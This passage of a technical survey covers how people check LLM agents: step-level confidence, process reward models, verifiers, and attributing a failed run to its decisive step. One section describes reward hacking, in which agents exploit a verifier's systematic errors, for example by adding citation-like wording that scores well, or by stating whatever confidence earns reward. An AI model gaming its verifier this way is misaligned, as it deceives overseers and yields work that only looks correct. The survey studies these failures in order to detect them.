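If early confidence is a poor guide, acting on it should help little. *Last Step Matters* tested this by comparing two existing methods. AUQ (agentic uncertainty quantification) checks the agent's stated confidence at every step. If it is below 0.8, the agent stops to reflect and revise its plan, and repeats this until its confidence rises or it runs out of steps. BrowseConf waits until the agent has finished. If the final confidence is below 0.9, the agent starts again, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. *Last Step Matters* allowed up to ten runs per question.

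Restarting gave more correct answers than reflecting for both models on all three research benchmarks, with a similar total number of steps. This may be because a simple threshold distinguished failing runs from successful ones better at the end of a run than halfway through. Halfway through, a threshold of 0.9 flagged 96% of the runs that would fail, but only 64% of the runs it flagged failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the same threshold flagged 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

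However, part of the advantage may come from differences other than timing. A restarted agent gets a clean context and a hint about its previous answer, while a reflecting agent keeps its old context.

Restarting also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. This is true of web research but not of the billing job, where an agent that reports low confidence at the end has already changed the live records and emailed the customers. The agent could still use the method by treating the work it does before changing any live records as a separate run. It would state its confidence in the finished draft and start again if that confidence was low.

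### Scoring forecasts at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to measure the calibration of forecasts made during a run. At chosen points in each run, the agent estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed. TC-ECE pools all these estimates and calculates their ordinary ECE, using the final result of each run as the outcome.

Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide errors. Suppose an agent states 0.6 confidence equally often at step 1 and step 10. If 80% of the step 1 cases and 40% of the step 10 cases succeed, the combined success rate is 60% and the measured error is zero, even though the forecasts were too low at step 1 and too high at step 10. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting whether the forecasts were too high or too low at each step.

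This made a difference in the paper's own data. When Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, its forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but the TC-ECE was only 0.125. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Its confidence in individual steps was too low throughout the same runs, so late in a run its step confidence needed to be raised and its forecasts lowered.

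They also compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. For each step, it predicted the success rate suggested by other runs of the same task.

| | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

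Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. On HotpotQA, the differences were too uncertain to show which was better. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions, its stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, but it was far too high.

The step number predicts the outcome well in ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail. But this baseline can't help a supervisor choose between two runs at the same step, because it gives both the same forecast. It is also well calibrated partly because it was trained on earlier runs, while the agents' own forecasts were not.

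Training can calibrate a bad forecast without making it informative. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC below 0.5, which means they tended to be higher in failing runs than in successful ones. Lin and colleagues adjusted them to match observed success rates, which turned almost every forecast into the same number. The TC-ECE fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498.

### Predicting failure and finding the wrong step

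The AUROCs in this section measure how well a score predicts the outcome of the whole task, so a signal could have a low AUROC and still be excellent at finding wrong steps. Suppose an agent gets a certain step wrong in half of its runs. It sometimes recovers, so 40% of those runs succeed, compared with 60% of the others. A perfect detector of that wrong step would have an AUROC of only 0.60 for the task's outcome, about the same as stated confidence had halfway through the research tasks in *Last Step Matters*.

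The wording of the question also matters. In the main experiment, the agents stated how likely their next action was to produce useful information, and the researchers compared this with whether the final answer was correct. An agent can be right that a search will be useful and still answer wrongly. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used two other prompts to ask about the final answer directly, but they tried these with only one model and two benchmarks.

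Conversely, a signal can predict failure without identifying a particular step, and the step number is the clearest example. SAUP and RUPA score each step, but their main tests combined those scores and compared the result with the outcome of the run. Ma and colleagues also found that the highest-risk step in each failed run could fall anywhere in the run. They used a risk score to pick out these steps, however, so this doesn't establish that the steps were wrong.

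One experiment with RUPA comes closer to testing single actions. The agent proposed several actions at each step and carried out the one with the lowest RUPA risk score. Qwen3.5-27B completed 21.3% of the command-line tasks this way, compared with 10.5% when it chose among its proposals at random and 14.1% when it chose by token entropy. The score must therefore contain some information about which action is better, although a step can have more than one right action.

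The ALFWorld runs give more direct evidence because Lin and colleagues could label every step. In runs that contained an error, the average confidence in the first wrong action was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. A supervisor who checked only actions below 0.8 would have missed many of these errors. Of the runs with an error, about six in ten got back to where they had been before it, but no more than one in ten succeeded. The researchers attribute the low success rate to the steps the agents used undoing their errors.

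The average confidence at the first error isn't enough to determine how well confidence ranks steps, because that also depends on the confidence agents give to right actions. A full test would label every step as right or wrong and compare confidence between right and wrong steps within the same run. For the billing job, it would check whether the tax-rate step has the lowest confidence of the six, regardless of the forecast for the whole task.

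## Step-level verification and process supervision

In the ALFWorld runs, agents gave their first wrong action an average confidence of about 0.85, so a supervisor can't rely on low confidence to find an agent's errors. A separate model can judge the steps instead, and its developers can train it with either of two kinds of feedback. Outcome supervision labels only the finished result and produces an outcome reward model, while process supervision labels each step and produces a process reward model. If the billing agent uses the wrong tax rate, process labels mark the tax-rate step as wrong, but an outcome label marks the whole run as a failure, and the reward model has to determine which of the six steps caused it.

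A process reward model is usually a language model with further training. It receives the request and the run up to a given step, and it outputs a probability p that the step is right. Training minimises

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Giving a wrong step a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while giving a right step the same probability adds only 0.11.

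The trained model can stop a doubtful action before the agent carries it out, supply rewards for training the agent, or choose the best of several finished runs. Choosing among runs requires one score per run, usually the product of the step scores or the lowest of them. These two methods can rank runs differently. A run with step scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95 has a higher product than a run with three scores of 0.70 (0.36 versus 0.34), but a lower minimum (0.40 versus 0.70).

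### Early experiments in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For process labels, people read 1,560 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on at least one wrong step.

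| What the solver learned from | Model that chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from written solutions hardly changed how often the answer was right, but it removed most of the faulty reasoning behind right answers. The type of reward model made little difference, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the disagreement between annotators. The outcome reward model's scores matched the human step labels more closely than the outcome labels it was trained on, although the researchers warned that this may be specific to the dataset.

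Process supervision had a clear advantage on MATH, a harder set of problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. The final process reward model, built on GPT-4, chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and was right 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

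The two reward models had different training sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference. A small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appeared only with more labels. The advantage also carried over to newly published science and mathematics exams, where the large process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

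In both projects, the labels marked only the first mistake. Later steps that build on an error, such as the recomputed totals in the billing job, are hard to call right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling prefixes. A prefix is the solution up to and including a given step, and it counts as wrong if it contains any error. Every longer prefix is then wrong too, so the first prefix that the model rejects marks the first error. This suits a written proof better than an agent's run, because an agent can repair its errors.

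### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with automatic ones. Another model finishes the problem eight times from each step of a solution. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a process reward model on hard labels and used its scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the rewards came from an outcome reward model.

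Suppose a billing run produced wrong invoices, and a checker has a copy of the company's systems. A second agent, which is better at finding old tax rates, finishes the job eight times from the state after each step.

| Starting point | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 (find the invoices) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| After step 2 (find the tax rate) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

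The success rate drops at step 2, where the first agent recorded the wrong rate. In the two successful continuations, the second agent looked the rate up again instead of trusting the record. Those two successes are enough to make step 2's hard label "correct", so only the soft label reveals the error.

Eight continuations is also a small sample. If the true success rate stays at 50% throughout a 100-step run, the number of successful continuations will still fall by five or more from one step to the next about once, just by chance.

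Testing every step takes many continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number with a binary search. The method first tests the middle of a failed solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, it searches the second half for the error, and if all fail, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the section until one step remains. With eight continuations per test, a solution of 64 steps takes 48 continuations instead of 512. The researchers collected more than 1.5 million labels this way.

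The search can identify the wrong step because it treats one successful continuation as proof that the earlier steps were right, and eight failures as proof that one of them was wrong. In the billing run, the search would begin after step 3. If the agent noticed the bad rate in one continuation and recovered, the search would move on to steps 4 to 6 and never test step 2. It would then probably identify the live write or the emails as the error. The search can also flag a correct step when the work so far is sound but the rest is hard. If continuations succeed only 10% of the time, all eight fail in 43% of tests.

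*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both mistakes to the label's dependence on the model that finishes the run as well as on the step. This seems to matter in practice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested how well reward models trained on different labels find errors. Models trained on human labels did best, even though they had the smallest dataset, followed by models trained on labels written by a language model. Models trained on continuation labels did worst despite having the largest dataset.

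Binary search is better suited to finding the point after which an agent can no longer recover, and *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) uses it this way on runs with tools. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves that every failed web run has exactly one first fatal step if the task was solvable at the start, the number of steps is limited, and the website always responds to the same action in the same way. The first fatal step is the first wrong step under the survival rule. Eight failed attempts can suggest that a step is fatal but not prove it. The agent redoes some sound work if the estimate of the first fatal step is too early, and keeps the fatal step if the estimate is too late.

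### Finding an error and correcting it

Models in 2023 were better at correcting an error than at finding it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step answers to puzzles such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.87% of cases. Human annotators without special expertise labelled four of the puzzle types and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

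The researchers then told PaLM 2, the model that had written the answers, which step was faulty, and it replaced that step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers chose the step at random. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. Simulations in which some steps were misidentified suggested that, for most puzzles, the corrections outweigh the new errors once about 60% to 70% of the steps are identified correctly.

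*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating the first error in a mathematics solution, even with a correct solution for comparison. By March 2026, the best of 20 models could locate the first error in 65.8% of agent runs. That accuracy is within the range that Tyen and colleagues found useful, but their puzzles were much simpler than an agent's work, and correcting an error in a real system can take more than rewriting a line.

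### Why agents are harder to check than mathematics

A line in a proof can be judged by whether it follows from the earlier ones, but an agent's step is harder to judge because it can be sensible and still achieve nothing. If the billing agent searches one archive for the old tax rate and finds nothing, the search wasn't a mistake, because the agent couldn't have known where the rate was. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to estimate whether an agent's action was right from how the run ended.

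The environment also changes between attempts. By tomorrow, some customers may have paid their invoices, or the finance department may answer differently. Some actions can't be retried at all, since nobody can unsend the emails to try step 6 again. For these reasons, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, consider continuation labels infeasible at scale for agents. Eight continuations from every step of a 100-step run also add nearly 40,000 steps if each runs to step 100, and each needs its own copy of the environment.

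A checker can avoid some of these problems by judging each action before it runs. In *MiRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work at a command line, a checking model examines each proposed step. If it considers the step likely to lead to failure, a teacher model writes a replacement, which the checker also examines. Only accepted steps run, so an early error doesn't spoil the rest of the attempt, and the researchers can see what the agent would have got wrong later. They discard the attempt if the teacher can't produce an acceptable step in three tries.

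### How well models judge an agent's steps

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, built the first human-labelled test of this ability for agents that use tools. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. Five models produced the trajectories on 200 tasks, which cover question answering, web research, function calling and customer service. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

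| Label | Meaning | Example from the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and advances the task | Finds the affected invoices |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or no effect | Tries a valid link that turns out to be dead |
| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | Applies today's tax rate to old invoices |

Every later step that depends on an error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an independent part of the task. In the billing job, a wrong tax rate would give steps 2 to 6 a −1, even though the arithmetic in step 3 is sound. These labels identify which work is unusable, but only the first −1 shows where the error occurred.

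Fan and colleagues therefore scored 20 models on the share of steps they labeled correctly and on how often they found the first error or correctly reported that there was none. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
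| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The step scores are less impressive than they look. Based on the published share of each label, a checker that marked every step as correct would get about 63% right, which is more than Llama 3.3 70B achieved. A checker can also do well on step labels without finding the original error, because errors carry forward. If it marks the wrong tax rate as correct and flags only the steps from the recomputed totals onwards, it gets five of the six billing labels right but misses the first error.

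The best model was not far behind people on step labels, though, since people don't fully agree on them either. The two annotators of each trajectory, who could both see suggestions from three language models, gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

Every model's accuracy fell on the longest quarter of the trajectories, by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on step labels and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on the first error. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that process reward models also become less reliable deeper into a mathematical solution. Searches that used their scores to choose among partial solutions did no better than generating complete solutions and picking the best one.

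The checkers also accepted too many steps as correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step may become clear only later, for example when the agent uses a document it found earlier or never returns to it. Checkers also sometimes rejected sound steps because they applied a rule that wasn't in the task.

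Training can discourage a checker from approving every step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a checker whose step reward on a failed run is the share of right steps it accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. In a run with 18 right steps and two wrong ones, a checker that approves everything labels 90% of the steps correctly but gets a step reward of 0. A checker that accepts 90% of the right steps and catches one of the two wrong steps gets 0.45. Because a checker early in training can't learn from a step reward of 0, 30% of the total reward depends only on whether it judges the whole run correctly.

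Imperfect step labels can still help in choosing among finished runs. Fan and colleagues had checkers select one of eight attempts at each task from the research benchmark GAIA. When DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) judged only the outcome, 56.6% of its selections were right. When it also used step labels to choose among the attempts it considered successful, the figure rose to 64.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would mean DeepSeek gained only four tasks. Gemini gained about two percentage points with the same method.

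### Scoring runs without step labels

Newer methods get finer scores from existing models without collecting any step labels. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, start from a weakness of the usual practice, in which a model reads a run and gives it a whole-number score. When such a judge compared two runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it gave both the same score 27% of the time. Their method instead takes the probabilities that the model assigns to all 20 possible scores and calculates the average:

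score = Σ (probability of each score × its value).

Suppose a judge scores two billing runs and gives 16 a probability of 0.6 for each. It puts the remaining 0.4 on 18 for the first run and on 8 for the second. An ordinary judge, which reports only the most likely score, would call this a tie, but the average scores are 16.8 and 12.8.

The researchers measured how often the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful run above a failed run at the same task, where chance is 50%. Increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three separate criteria raised it to 78.3%, while no single criterion exceeded 76.4%. The researchers scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 by using the method to choose among several runs. A perfect selector with access to every run on the public leaderboard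 would have scored 98.9%.

These comparisons concern whole runs, but Kwok and colleagues also apply the verifier during a run. Its score tends to rise from step to step, so they use it to track progress. But the score can keep rising through a wrong step, so the method would need a test like AgentProcessBench to show that it locates errors.

Progress Advantage, the method in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, gives each action a score by comparing two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning (the reference) and one from after it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so an action that became more likely is probably a good one. The score is

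A = β ln(π_trained / π_reference),

where the two π are the probabilities that the versions give to the action, and β is a constant for how strongly training held the model to the reference. If the probability of looking up the old tax rate rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm is 1.10. If the probability of using a remembered rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1, it is −0.69.

The formula can be derived from the training objective. When training rewards success but penalises departures from the reference model, the best possible model gives each action the probability π_reference × exp(A/β), where A is how much better the action is than the average action in that situation. Taking logarithms gives the score. The derivation holds even when the environment responds unpredictably, but it assumes that training found the best possible model, which outsiders can hardly check.

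The researchers generated eight attempts per task on four agent benchmarks and used the score to pick one. With Gemma4-4B, this raised the average success rate from 33.1% for a random pick to 38.8%, and with Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% to 62.1%. They also tested how well the score predicted the outcome of customer-service runs by four models. Averaging their results gives these AUROCs:

| | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
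|---|---|---|
| Progress Advantage | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Neither method was consistently better. The researchers chose how to combine the token scores separately for each application, which makes Progress Advantage look better, although it still beat the other baselines under one fixed rule. The score also requires both versions of a model and their token probabilities, and developers rarely release every version. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, the score found a successful attempt for every puzzle when computed with the true reference model, but improved on random choice by only 4.1 points with a substitute.

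Progress Advantage can locate a step directly, because a checker can pick the step with the lowest score. On a benchmark of failed runs, this came close to a method trained for the purpose on one of two sets of tasks. (The next section covers the diagnosis of runs known to have failed.)

### Verifiers that share the agent's blind spots

A verifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the billing agent uses the wrong rate in 40 of 100 runs. A verifier that independently catches 80% of these errors misses eight. If it also accepts the wrong rate in 30 of the 40 runs and catches 80% of the other ten errors, it misses 32. Progress Advantage has the same limitation. If both versions of the model assign the same probability to the wrong rate, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the score is zero.

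Even without a shared belief, a well-written wrong answer can mislead a verifier. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to language models being trained mostly on correct or nearly correct solutions. Their verifier, which can run Python code, checks a solution in two directions. Working forward, it breaks the solution into small steps and checks that each follows from the last. Working backward, it starts from the answer and checks that the solution meets every condition of the problem.

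Their 4-billion-parameter version chose among 128 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 79.0% of its choices were correct. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model reached 70.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter outcome reward model reached 55.4%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the process reward model scored 95.4% and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.3%.

All these tests were in mathematics, where a calculation can expose many mistakes. To expose an outdated tax rate, the verifier needs to open the tax authority's own schedule. Checking backward would at least lead it there, since the verifier would start from a customer's new total and look for the record that supports the rate used to calculate it.

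### Agents that learn to please the verifier

A verifier's mistakes matter more when an agent makes many attempts. Suppose an agent solves a hard task in 1% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted attempts are then right, because wrong attempts outnumber right ones 99 to 1.

Training an agent on the verifier's scores adds to the problem, because the agent learns to do whatever scores well. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained directly on a process reward model can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. A billing agent might learn to write "according to the official schedule" beside every rate if the verifier scores cited figures higher. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when the verifier keeps learning too, it and the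 agent can adapt to each other, so that scores improve while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines. An agent rewarded for its stated confidence may similarly learn to state whatever level of confidence earns the most reward.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against the declared inputs and outputs of the operation it uses. The program needs no step labels, and persuasive wording can't change its result. But like the software that checks tool calls for missing fields, it would accept a plausible but wrong tax rate. A billing rule could require the agent to open the schedule before writing a rate, but an agent in training could learn to open the schedule and ignore it. The company would still need to compare a sample of the rates with the schedule and keep those comparisons out of the agent's training.

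## Finding the decisive error after a failure

Once a run has failed, a checker can use the outcome and the full record to work out which steps caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, but they disagree about which steps it should find.

Suppose the billing agent searches the wrong year's invoices, notices the mistake and repeats the search correctly. It then applies today's tax rate. In step 4, the test on the copy produces a warning that the new totals differ from ten invoices the finance department has already corrected by hand. The agent ignores the warning, updates the live records and emails the customers.

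| What attribution looks for | Answer for this run |
|---|---|
| The first error | Step 1, the search of the wrong year |
| The earliest error whose correction would rescue the run | Step 2, the wrong tax rate |
| All uncorrected errors that contributed | Step 2 and step 4, the ignored warning |

The first error is the easiest to define, but it doesn't explain the failure if the agent has already repaired it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the rescue definition, which counts an error as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Heeding the warning in step 4 could also have rescued the billing run, and a company worried about wrong figures in general might learn more from that step than from the tax rate.

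Under the rescue definition, which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps become correct too. Taken literally, this makes even the repaired search in step 1 decisive, because a run with no mistakes from step 1 onwards succeeds. If the same agent instead continues on its own after step 1 is corrected, it will probably still apply today's rate and fail.

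Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, look for every step that was wrong given what came before it, was not corrected by a later step, and contributed to the failure. They dropped the rescue test because several errors often cause a failure together, and annotators usually can't rerun a task to see whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure.

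### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues introduced automated failure attribution in 2025 with Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a judge has to name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

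With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for naming the agent was to read the whole record at once, which was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was to read one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake, but this was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for choosing a step at random. On the longest records, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Newer models do much better from a single reading. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46.4% of the benchmark's runs from automatically generated systems. Those runs have at most ten steps. It found the step in 22.4% of the runs from a hand-built system, which can exceed 100 steps.

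The model then turned each record into a graph, with links showing where a problem in earlier work carried over into later work. A second agent started from a suspicious point and followed the links backwards, checking each link against the record. This raised the two scores to 55.2% and 29.3%.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the record of a failed task can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. A replay can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. The checker restores the environment to the moment before that step, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue.

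*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for that step leads to success. This rule can pick out a step that didn't cause the failure, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try regardless of the replacement. If 20% of reruns succeed this way, at least one of five reruns will succeed 67% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this luck with a placebo, in which the run is restored and the agent continues from its original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the placebo's success rate, in percentage points. The tasks resemble the billing job, with agents issuing refunds, handling product recalls and recording damaged stock in a simulated company. In one failed run, a required email to a customer was missing or incomplete. The agent completed the task in all five continuations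 with a better email and in one of five with the original action, so the replacement scored 80. Another model identified the refund one step earlier as the error and changed its amount. All five continuations then failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund, so this diagnosis scored −60.

The benchmark contains 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 models, 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. A replacement can score well if it works, even if it comes after the original cause. In the billing run, a replacement that made the agent investigate the warning could score as well as one that corrected the rate.

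A replay is informative only if the restored environment behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, but 9 of the 24 continued differently from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the random number generator's current position, and including it removed every difference. Canale and Soulis guard against such problems by checking that the replay reproduces each earlier observation exactly before they change anything.

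Another method compares complete runs, without restoring any state. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) repeated each failed task several times and looked for actions that recurred in the failed runs. This identified the responsible action in 29.35% of the Who&When failures. For the billing job, the reruns would need a copy of the company's systems.

### Tracing what became of each error

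A failed run usually contains many errors that didn't cause the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained uncorrected but didn't affect later work.

Their method, TrajDebug, uses these differences to narrow the search. A model lists possible errors in the run. For each one, it must quote the mistaken statement or action and the instruction or result that the error contradicts. The model then groups errors about the same matter and judges whether the agent resolved them and whether they had a lasting effect. A lasting effect can be an irreversible change, a mistake carried into later steps or the final result, or a repair that took more than half of the run. The model chooses the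 decisive error from those that had a lasting effect.

In the billing run, the search of the wrong year would not be a candidate for the decisive error because the agent quickly corrected it. The tax rate and the ignored warning would remain candidates. Across seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug identified the exact step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model only read the record.

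### Learning without step labels

Labeling steps takes a lot of expert time, so two methods from 2026 are designed to learn to recognize errors without step labels. Both represent each step by a language model's internal activations.

In July, Yeh and colleagues introduced OAT, which trains a small network only on successful runs to learn how activations normally change from step to step. When a run fails, OAT flags the steps furthest from the expected path. The researchers measured it with F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that were wrong with the share of wrong steps that were flagged. After training on 100 successful runs, OAT improved F1 by 20% over prompted language models on similar tasks and by 7% on unfamiliar ones. Like SAUP, OAT might overlook an outdated tax rate, because searching for a rate is a normal step in the billing job.

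SOAP, which Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, introduced in October, learns from failed runs. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP looks for patterns that ordinary steps share and gives a high error score to steps that fit them poorly. The highest score may still belong to a consequence of the error, such as a failed retry. The researchers call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, SOAP estimates how strongly each later step draws on each earlier one and adjusts the scores:

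new score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it,

where steps that depend on it more strongly count for more in the average, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong search scores 0.4 and the only step that depends on it, a failed retry, scores 0.6. If γ is 0.5, the search rises to 0.7, while the retry stays at 0.6 because nothing depends on it.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of test runs from the automatically generated part of Who&When. The best prompted method using the same model found 39.7%, and OAT, which was designed to return a set of steps, found 16.7%. In practice, SOAP still needs some labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

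### Long records and unread evidence

A judge may settle on a plausible cause before it has read the evidence for a better one. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, tested whether telling the judge to keep looking would help. Its benchmark, MegaRCA-Mix, has 50 human-labelled failures, whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judge opens files from the record as it needs them and classifies the first consequential error, which may lie with the model, the software around it, the environment or the grader.

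Their method, Continual Search, gives the judge three more turns after its first answer, with instructions to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. This raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction, so the instruction to search isn't always what helps. Opus gained nothing on the longest third of the records.

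Finding every error in a long record is harder still. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels 841 errors in 148 records of research and programming tasks. Its joint accuracy measures whether a judge correctly gives both the location and the category of an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original tests, scored 11%. Continual Search raised GPT-5.5's score from 14.3% to 20.7% and Opus 4.8's from 13.3% to 15.2%. Taking a vote among four separate Opus answers cost almost twice as much as Continual Search and gave a lower F1 than a single answer.

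Extra passes made the judges worse on short records. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, where the median record has only 2,400 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437 and Opus 4.8's from 0.373 to 0.349. Raj and colleagues think this happened because the judge had already read almost everything, so further instructions only pressured it to change its answer.

### Checking an agent's earlier doubts

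A supervisor can use the diagnosis of a failed run to check the confidence the agent stated at each step. If the billing agent gave the faulty tax-rate step 0.60 and every other step more than 0.95, it was correctly least confident in the step that failed. If it gave the tax-rate step 0.97, the supervisor should trust its confidence less on similar steps. Over many diagnosed runs, the company can measure how often the agent's least certain step contained the decisive error, and use the result to decide which steps to check in later runs.

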